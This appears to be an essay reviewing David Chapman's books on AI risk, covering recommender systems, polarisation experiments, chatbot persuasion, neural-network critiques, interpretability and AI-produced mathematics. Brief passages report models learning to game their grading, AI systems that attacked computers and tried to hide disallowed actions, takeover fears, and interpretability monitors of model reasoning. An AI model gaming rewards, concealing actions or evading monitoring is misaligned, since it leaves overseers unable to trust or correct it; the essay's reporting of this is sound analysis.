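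### Power without a mind

In the chapter *What is the Scary kind of AI?*, Chapman thinks the usual explanations of what would make an AI dangerous fail to identify the danger. These explanations are that it would be conscious, have its own goals, or be extremely intelligent. In *Fluidity*, the audiobook edition of his work, he links to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have intentions. Whether a cell "really" pursues a bacterium is a nebulous question, and the answer doesn't change what happens to the bacterium. He argues likewise that the disaster in an AI disaster story can still happen if the AI has no "real" agency.

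Chapman says superintelligence should scare us only to the extent that it gives a machine great power. An AI could cut off a country's electricity only if it could get into the computers that run the grid, and a hostile army that got into them could do the same. He therefore worries about large, unchecked pools of power, such as badly secured computers and huge databases of personal information, whoever or whatever ends up using them. People can reduce these pools now, without first settling when superintelligence will arrive or what its goals will be.

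This is sensible, but it works less well against an AI that could find sources of power nobody had thought of, which many AI safety researchers fear. Chapman grants that such an AI is possible in principle but says no one has any idea how to stop it.

### Mooglebook

Chapman worries most about AI's power to influence what people read and believe. In the chapter *Apocalypse now*, his main example is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements each user sees. Readers call the scenario "Mooglebook AI", after his mock name for the big technology companies.

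Chapman's argument begins with advertising. Companies that sell advertisements earn more when people spend longer on their sites, so they adjust their recommender systems to increase engagement, which means clicks, replies and viewing time. Ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, for example, estimated how likely a user was to respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. A calm post about a housing plan might have a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and those two terms would give it a score of about 0.19. A post that calls the plan's opponents heartless might have only a 4% chance of a like but a 5% chance of a reply, which would give it about 0.70. The insulting post would rank higher, although nobody at the company chose to promote insults.

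People who post then see what spreads and write more of it. Chapman thinks that over many rounds this produces new viral ideologies that nobody designed, which he calls artificial ideologies. They draw people into opposed political tribes, and each tribe's angriest posts anger the other. The audiobook notes on Chartable mention Scott Alexander's short story *Sort By Controversial*, which takes the idea to an extreme. In the story, a small company trains a program to write statements that half of its readers find obviously true and the other half find outrageous. The company falls apart after the programmers test one on themselves.

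Chapman believes something similar is happening to real institutions. Civil servants, journalists and professors use social media too, and they take its quarrels to work. As they put more effort into the conflict, their organisations get worse at governing, reporting or teaching. People then lose trust in those organisations and may attack systems they depend on for survival. Chapman describes the decay of critical institutions as "not just likely, but well under way". In a more extreme scenario, text generators tuned for engagement stir up political movements that start a world war.

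The machines don't have to understand politics or want anything for this to happen. No person has to want the outcome either, which is why Chapman suspects it may already be too late to shut the systems down. An executive who switched off engagement ranking would probably lose users to a competitor who kept it. But companies have more choice than this suggests. Twitter's formula also gave a weight of −74 to reactions such as asking to see less of something. If just 1% of users reacted to the insulting post that way, its score would fall below zero.

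In *Moderate apocalypses*, a MetaFilter discussion started by chavenet (2025), one commenter wrote that the scenario "relies on an overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimates how well people adapt. Another complained that Chapman uses "AI" to cover web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills. The second complaint is partly about how he uses the word, since recommender systems do learn from data, and Chapman's point is that such ordinary software can do great harm. The first complaint raises a factual question, and researchers have run experiments that bear on it.

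### What the experiments found

There is good evidence that engagement ranking favours hostility. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for each of about 800 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from accounts that user followed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% of the newest political posts. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political picks, and said these made them feel worse about their political opponents.

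It is harder to show that such posts change people. The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random half of their participants a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. After three months, those with the newest-first feed had spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Chapman's account of why companies rank by engagement. On Facebook they had also seen less uncivil content, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant difference in how polarised the two groups were.

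Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the related idea of the echo chamber in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They cut the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again for three months. None of their eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

These results count against any version of the scenario in which the feed quickly makes people hate each other and changing the feed quickly reverses the effect. However, Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that the ordinary feed carried less misinformation for part of the experiment. The comparison may therefore have made Meta's usual algorithm look better than it was.

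Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without the company's help and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes. The extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others. After about a week, people who saw fewer of them felt a little over two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt a little over two points colder. Each shift was about as large as the change in the average American's feelings over three years.

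Despite the alarming comparison with three years, a change of two points a week could not go on for long, because within months many people would have no warmth left to lose. The effect must either level off or fade, and a ten-day study can't show which. The experiment does show that hostile posts cause some hostility, which is the part of Chapman's mechanism that the Meta studies had put in doubt.

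In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing recruitment. In 2023 they assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. Among people who had used the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm moved some political opinions to the right. For example, these users became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

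This asymmetry matters for the Meta results because Facebook and Instagram users had used algorithmically ranked feeds for years before the researchers turned the ranking off. Some of the ranking's effects on their friendships, subscriptions and opinions may have persisted. The X study is evidence that an algorithm can draw people to a political side, but it also found no change in how people felt about the two parties, so it isn't evidence that the algorithm makes the sides hate each other more.

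All of these experiments are limited because they change one user's feed at a time, while that user's friends, newspapers and politicians carry on as before. If engagement ranking harms a society mainly by changing what journalists write and which politicians succeed, it harms people in both groups of the experiment, so comparing the groups would not reveal that harm. *Machine culture*, a theoretical paper on how machines affect the spread of ideas, argues that recommender algorithms are changing how people learn from one another. Such a change could take a generation.

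Evidence from longer periods doesn't clearly support Chapman, though. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, found that polarisation had risen most among the groups least likely to be online, including people over 65. Chapman could answer that older people watch television programmes made by people who are online all day. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because even people who never use social media would then count as harmed by it.

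Social media might divide people even without a recommendation algorithm. Outrage Overload's *When AI Starts Shaping What We Believe* describes a study in which computational social scientist Petter Törnberg and his team built a simple platform without one. Outrage still rose, and users still sorted themselves into tribes. However, the users were language models playing the part of people, a limitation ncase (2025) discusses in *signal boost autumn 2025*. The result suggests that removing the algorithm might not be enough to prevent division, but it gives little indication of how much the algorithm adds.

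Chapman's worry now also applies to chatbots, which can write persuasive messages as well as select them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and more than a third of a conversation's effect could remain a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This fits Chapman's general complaint, since developers optimised for one measurable result and lost something they had not measured.

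The effects are also large by the standards of political campaigning. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. But the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade people to do that.

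### Seven kinds of action

Chapman doesn't wait for this evidence to settle the matter. His chapter on practical actions recommends seven things:

- End digital surveillance.
- Develop secure computer systems and make them compulsory.
- Mistrust machine learning, the family of methods behind most current AI, because it is unreliable.
- Use science and engineering to understand current systems and build safer ones.
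- Spurn artificial ideology.
- Recognise that AI is probably doing more harm than good.
- Give AI a bad public image.

Chapman puts ending surveillance first because he considers databases of personal information a main resource for harmful AI. He wants people to block tracking on their own devices and to press for laws that limit what companies may collect. Metacast's notes to the audiobook chapter link to examples of both. The FBI has recommended ad blockers as protection against criminals, and in 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Kochava, a company that sold location data that could reveal visits to abortion clinics and places of worship.

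There are good reasons to want such limits anyway, but they might do less to prevent the recommender scenario than Chapman hopes. A company can rank posts by what its users do on its own site, so a law against buying and selling personal data would leave most of the recommender system intact. The law would also have to cover likes, replies and viewing time. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their effect, so an AI may not need personal data to be persuasive.

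Chapman's proposal to improve computer security is stronger. In many stories of AI disaster, the machine gains power by breaking into other computers, which Chapman says is easy now because companies have little incentive to prevent it. Better security would protect against criminals and hostile governments even if no AI ever went wrong, and one country can start on it without waiting for others.

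His case for bad publicity depends on who pays for AI. According to the notes to Fluidity, he believed most of the money came from the advertising industry, whose main motive may have been to improve its image. If AI became an embarrassment, the companies would stop paying for it. That was a reasonable guess about Google and Meta in early 2023, but it doesn't fit companies that make their money by selling AI. Bad publicity could still drive away their customers or lead to stricter laws, but they have much more to lose by stopping.

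### Readers and rivals

The book has received little published response. A Goodreads page lists ten ratings and three reviews, and most of the detailed criticism comes from short discussions on LessWrong and MetaFilter.

The fullest LessWrong review welcomed the middle ground and liked Chapman's suggestion that governments should treat AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, much as they treat carcinogens. The reviewer pointed out that consumer protection has a record of success and that people can work on it without the skills theoretical research demands. But the reviewer thought Chapman too quickly dismissed alignment theory (the study of how to give an AI goals that match what people want) as abstract and implausible. The objection is fair, because Chapman's argument that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence could equally be a reason for more people to work on the problem.

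Chapman also wrote that people had described a few dozen plausible ways for AI to go badly and none that lead to a good outcome. Another LessWrong reader disagreed, mainly citing the hypothesis that different minds, including artificial ones, tend to form the same basic concepts, which would make an AI's thinking easier to read and correct. That hypothesis offers some hope but doesn't yet describe how things go well. The same reader argued that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. Many have been wrong, but engineers and journalists warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before one did in 2005.

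Chapman concludes that we should shut AI down unless someone finds a specific path to a good outcome. The most serious objection he faces came from a reader, who replied that a ban would be very hard to impose because each company and country gains by racing ahead whatever the others do. Someone asked how it could be rational to race towards something likely to kill you, and nobody in the thread answered. One possible answer is that a competitor may think the danger is small, or expect to face it anyway if others carry on. Todd argues in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that a pause would have to include China and won't be practical without a way to verify that everyone is observing it. Chapman's measures on security and data collection mostly avoid this problem, because a country that adopts them alone still benefits.

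Many AI safety researchers have become more worried about the extreme scenarios that Chapman set aside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome if governments don't halt development. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

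That is close to what Chapman says about recommender systems, where the score is engagement. But in Chapman's scenario the software never seeks power, and the damage comes from what people do to one another under its influence. In Christiano's, the AI systems take control. Secure computers would help in both cases, but a law against collecting personal data would do little to stop an AI system that was already trying to escape human control.

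## What does Chapman say is wrong with neural networks, and has he been right?

Chapman bases his advice to mistrust machine learning on a technical argument in *Gradient Dissent*, the companion to *Better without AI*. *Gradient Dissent* is a pun on gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks.

A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by multiplying and adding with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. ml4a's *how neural networks are trained* compares training to getting down a mountain by repeatedly stepping in the steepest downhill direction. Height represents the network's error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 3. Given the input 2, it outputs 6, but the right answer is 10, so its squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, and a downhill step of one tenth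 of the slope raises the weight to 4.6. The output is then 9.2 and the squared error 0.64. Large networks have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for all of them at once.

Gradient descent reduces a network's error by any available route. Nobody decides how the trained network will get its answers, and usually nobody knows how it does. Most of Chapman's criticisms follow from this. The notes to Fluidity call neural networks "extremely expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable, deceptive, data hungry, and inherently limited". "Deceptive" here means that a network can pass its tests for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, so people trust it with work it can't do. It doesn't imply that the network intends to lie. Chapman wants governments to regulate the technology and engineers to avoid it and eventually replace it.

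### What image classifiers look at

Chapman's best example is the image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows. In 2016 he suggested that classifiers probably "cheat" by using colour and texture. He generalises this in *Gradient Dissent*, where he says they work by checking for a vast number of "simple, shallow patterns" at once. The notes to Fluidity list the research he relies on, starting with a blogger's discovery that classifiers mistook a leopard-print sofa for a big cat.

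Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, tested the idea with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22% of the time. Geirhos told The Register (2019) that texture might be "the easiest solution" for a network, because a car's outline is large and changes with the viewpoint, while a tyre pattern is small and distinctive.

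*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier that could not use overall shape. It took square patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture, scored each patch against 1,000 possible categories, and added up the scores. Its top five guesses included the right category 87.6% of the time. Ordinary networks of the period did only a little better, so they may not have gained much from overall shape.

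Classifiers are easy to fool partly because they rely on shallow patterns. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) altered the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network's classification changed from panda, with 58% confidence, to gibbon, with 99% confidence.

Chapman is right about the classifiers of the 2010s, but "unfixably" is too strong for this fault. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, its preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023), which is on Chapman's reading list, reports 87% for a much larger network of a different design.

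### Separating language from facts

A text generator such as ChatGPT learns both facts and grammar by adjusting the same weights to predict the next word. This makes it hard to trace the source of a false statement, or to correct one fact without disturbing others. Chapman proposed separating language from facts, with a fairly small network handling the language and the facts coming from a searchable collection of text that people could inspect and edit.

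The papers he cites in the notes to Fluidity make this plausible. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built RETRO, a system that looks up passages similar to the one it is writing and uses them to predict what comes next. With a database of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many weights. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained networks on simple stories that used only words a young child would know, to find out how small a network could be and still write coherent English. Networks with under 10 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, wrote fluent stories of their own. In *Silo Language Models*, Min and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on text free of copyright problems and kept riskier text in a separate database. The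 database closed about 90% of the performance gap with a network trained on everything, and its owners could delete documents from it at any time.

Developers have since adopted half of this idea. Chatbots now routinely search the web or a company's files before they answer, but they still run on enormous networks. The small networks in *TinyStories* also depended on large ones, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories they were trained on. And a language model can still misreport a page even when it has found the right one.

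### Bad science and working machines

Chapman makes two separate complaints about the field, one about how researchers work and one about what their machines can do. His 2018 essay on Meaningness, *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, contains both.

Chapman complains that many AI papers report only what percentage a program scored on a task. Such a paper tests no hypothesis, so nobody learns why the program succeeded or where it will fail. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the program and the task systematically, but benchmark competitions give them little reason to. He compares the field to social psychology before its replication crisis, when researchers seldom repeated one another's work or reported failures. A week after he posted the essay, the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*,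 which made a similar case with many detailed examples.

Chapman explained his doubts about machine learning by comparing it to an automatic dishwasher in a 1950s advertisement. The dishwasher is a box that sprays hot water, and however well it washes glasses, it won't lead to a household robot. But a viewer who sees dirty dishes, then clean ones, may imagine a robot with arms standing at the sink, and expect it to make the beds as well. Similarly, he suggested that neural translation from Mandarin might be an expensive and unreliable way to store pairs of phrases in a lookup table.

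Machine-learning researchers reply that a method can work before anyone understands it. In 2012 a network with 60 million adjustable weights learned to classify images from only about a million examples. Conventional wisdom held that a network with so many weights would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but it classified new images well (The India Forum, 2025). Researchers also point to the brain, which works although nobody can explain how.

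In a mock dialogue, Chapman answers the argument that neural networks should succeed because brains do. His imaginary researcher says that networks, like brains, can in principle perform any computation, and the reply is "So can my phone." Artificial neurons descend from a 1943 model that neuroscience has long since moved beyond, so the brain's success is poor evidence that artificial networks will succeed. Chapman doesn't deny that networks sometimes work, but he says that if you don't know why one gets your advertising 0.73% more clicks, the gain "might reverse tomorrow".

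That is a good reason to be careful with a network, but you can't predict from it what networks will be able to do. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency, although boilers sometimes exploded. Chapman's complaint about scientific practice could be entirely correct even if his doubts about the technology turn out to be wrong.

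### What researchers have found inside

Chapman wanted researchers to find out what a trained network does when it performs a task that matters to its users, rather than compare training methods. He cited early examples of such research, including work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues on how an image classifier detects curves.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since reported a much stronger result. Researchers had long struggled with neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as a famous one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons to represent each concept separately. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts before they could study the network. Cammarata instead blames ordinary flaws in the design of early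 networks and weak tools for studying them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the classifier in the early studies, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were.

His working hypothesis is that the same holds for most neurons in very large language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a related finding from Goodfire that removing 92% of the neuron activations in a language model, weakest first, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter much at any one moment. It is unknown whether any of this applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

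Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to explain why a model did something. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. A complete account of the mechanisms proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems.

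Anthropic has had more success at translating a model's internal activity into words. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the middle of the network would affect its output on average, and uses that estimate to list the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved it by sorting the activity into clusters and discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

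This is close to what Chapman asked for, and he can no longer call the subject neglected. His claim that networks are poorly understood has held up better. Companies still deploy them first and investigate afterwards, and the investigations have become more serious. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions. This is deception in a much stronger sense than Chapman's.

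### Reasoning in steps

Chapman called neural networks inherently limited, but he worried that text generators might become superhuman at multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding attempts that reach the right answer.

AI systems can now solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a system called AxiomProver solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours without help. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The lookup-table theory can't explain these results, because there were no existing solutions to look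 up.

So Chapman's worry was better founded than his claim about inherent limits. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to follow. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so people who read its output may miss some of its reasoning.

The audiobook of *Gradient Dissent*, which appeared between July 2024 and January 2025, contains the same charges against neural networks as the text. Chapman's 2026 essay on web frameworks is about human judgement, not whether neural networks are a dead end.

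### Has AI sped up science?

The fourth chapter of *Better without AI* disputes the main argument for building powerful AI, that it would greatly speed up science and medicine. Chapman thinks powerful AI may be "unnecessary, or even irrelevant" for that. He doubts that intelligence is what science lacks. Progress requires experiments, and he thinks the usual proposals to speed it up by having AI automate experiments are mistaken. He also thinks breakthroughs depend on unusual groups of people working together, so societies could make much faster progress just by removing the obstacles they put in scientists' way. He allows that narrow systems for particular technical tasks would probably be useful and safe.

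Recent results in mathematics count against this view. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model", not to a specialised theorem-prover. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

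About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean relieves a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they depend on. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of them had Lean code.

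Lean checks only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper's title. On the mathematicians' network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to Xena's estimate that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code didn't even state the main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. That still leaves some 250 theorems, and new results continue to appear. In December OpenAI claimed in six papers to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the proposition that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.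 The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

Lean also makes the unreliability Chapman criticizes less of a problem in mathematics. A network can make any number of mistakes on the way to a proof if a separate, well-understood program rejects invalid proofs. Chapman could welcome that as engineering. But it helps only where somebody can write such a checker, and nobody has one for a medical diagnosis or a news summary.

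He could also say that mathematicians want more than true theorems. In his 2018 essay, he says they look for truths that are interesting and explanatory, and Lean certifies neither quality. But the problems were interesting enough that people spent decades on them, and mathematicians are using the same tools in their own research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their papers formally. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, wrote in his introduction to the post that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

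None of this refutes Chapman's argument about experiments, because proofs don't require them. In the natural sciences, AI has contributed to major improvements in weather prediction and drug design, as Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Much of that progress came from the kind of specialised systems Chapman expected to be useful. A drug candidate that AI designs quickly still has to go through years of trials in patients.
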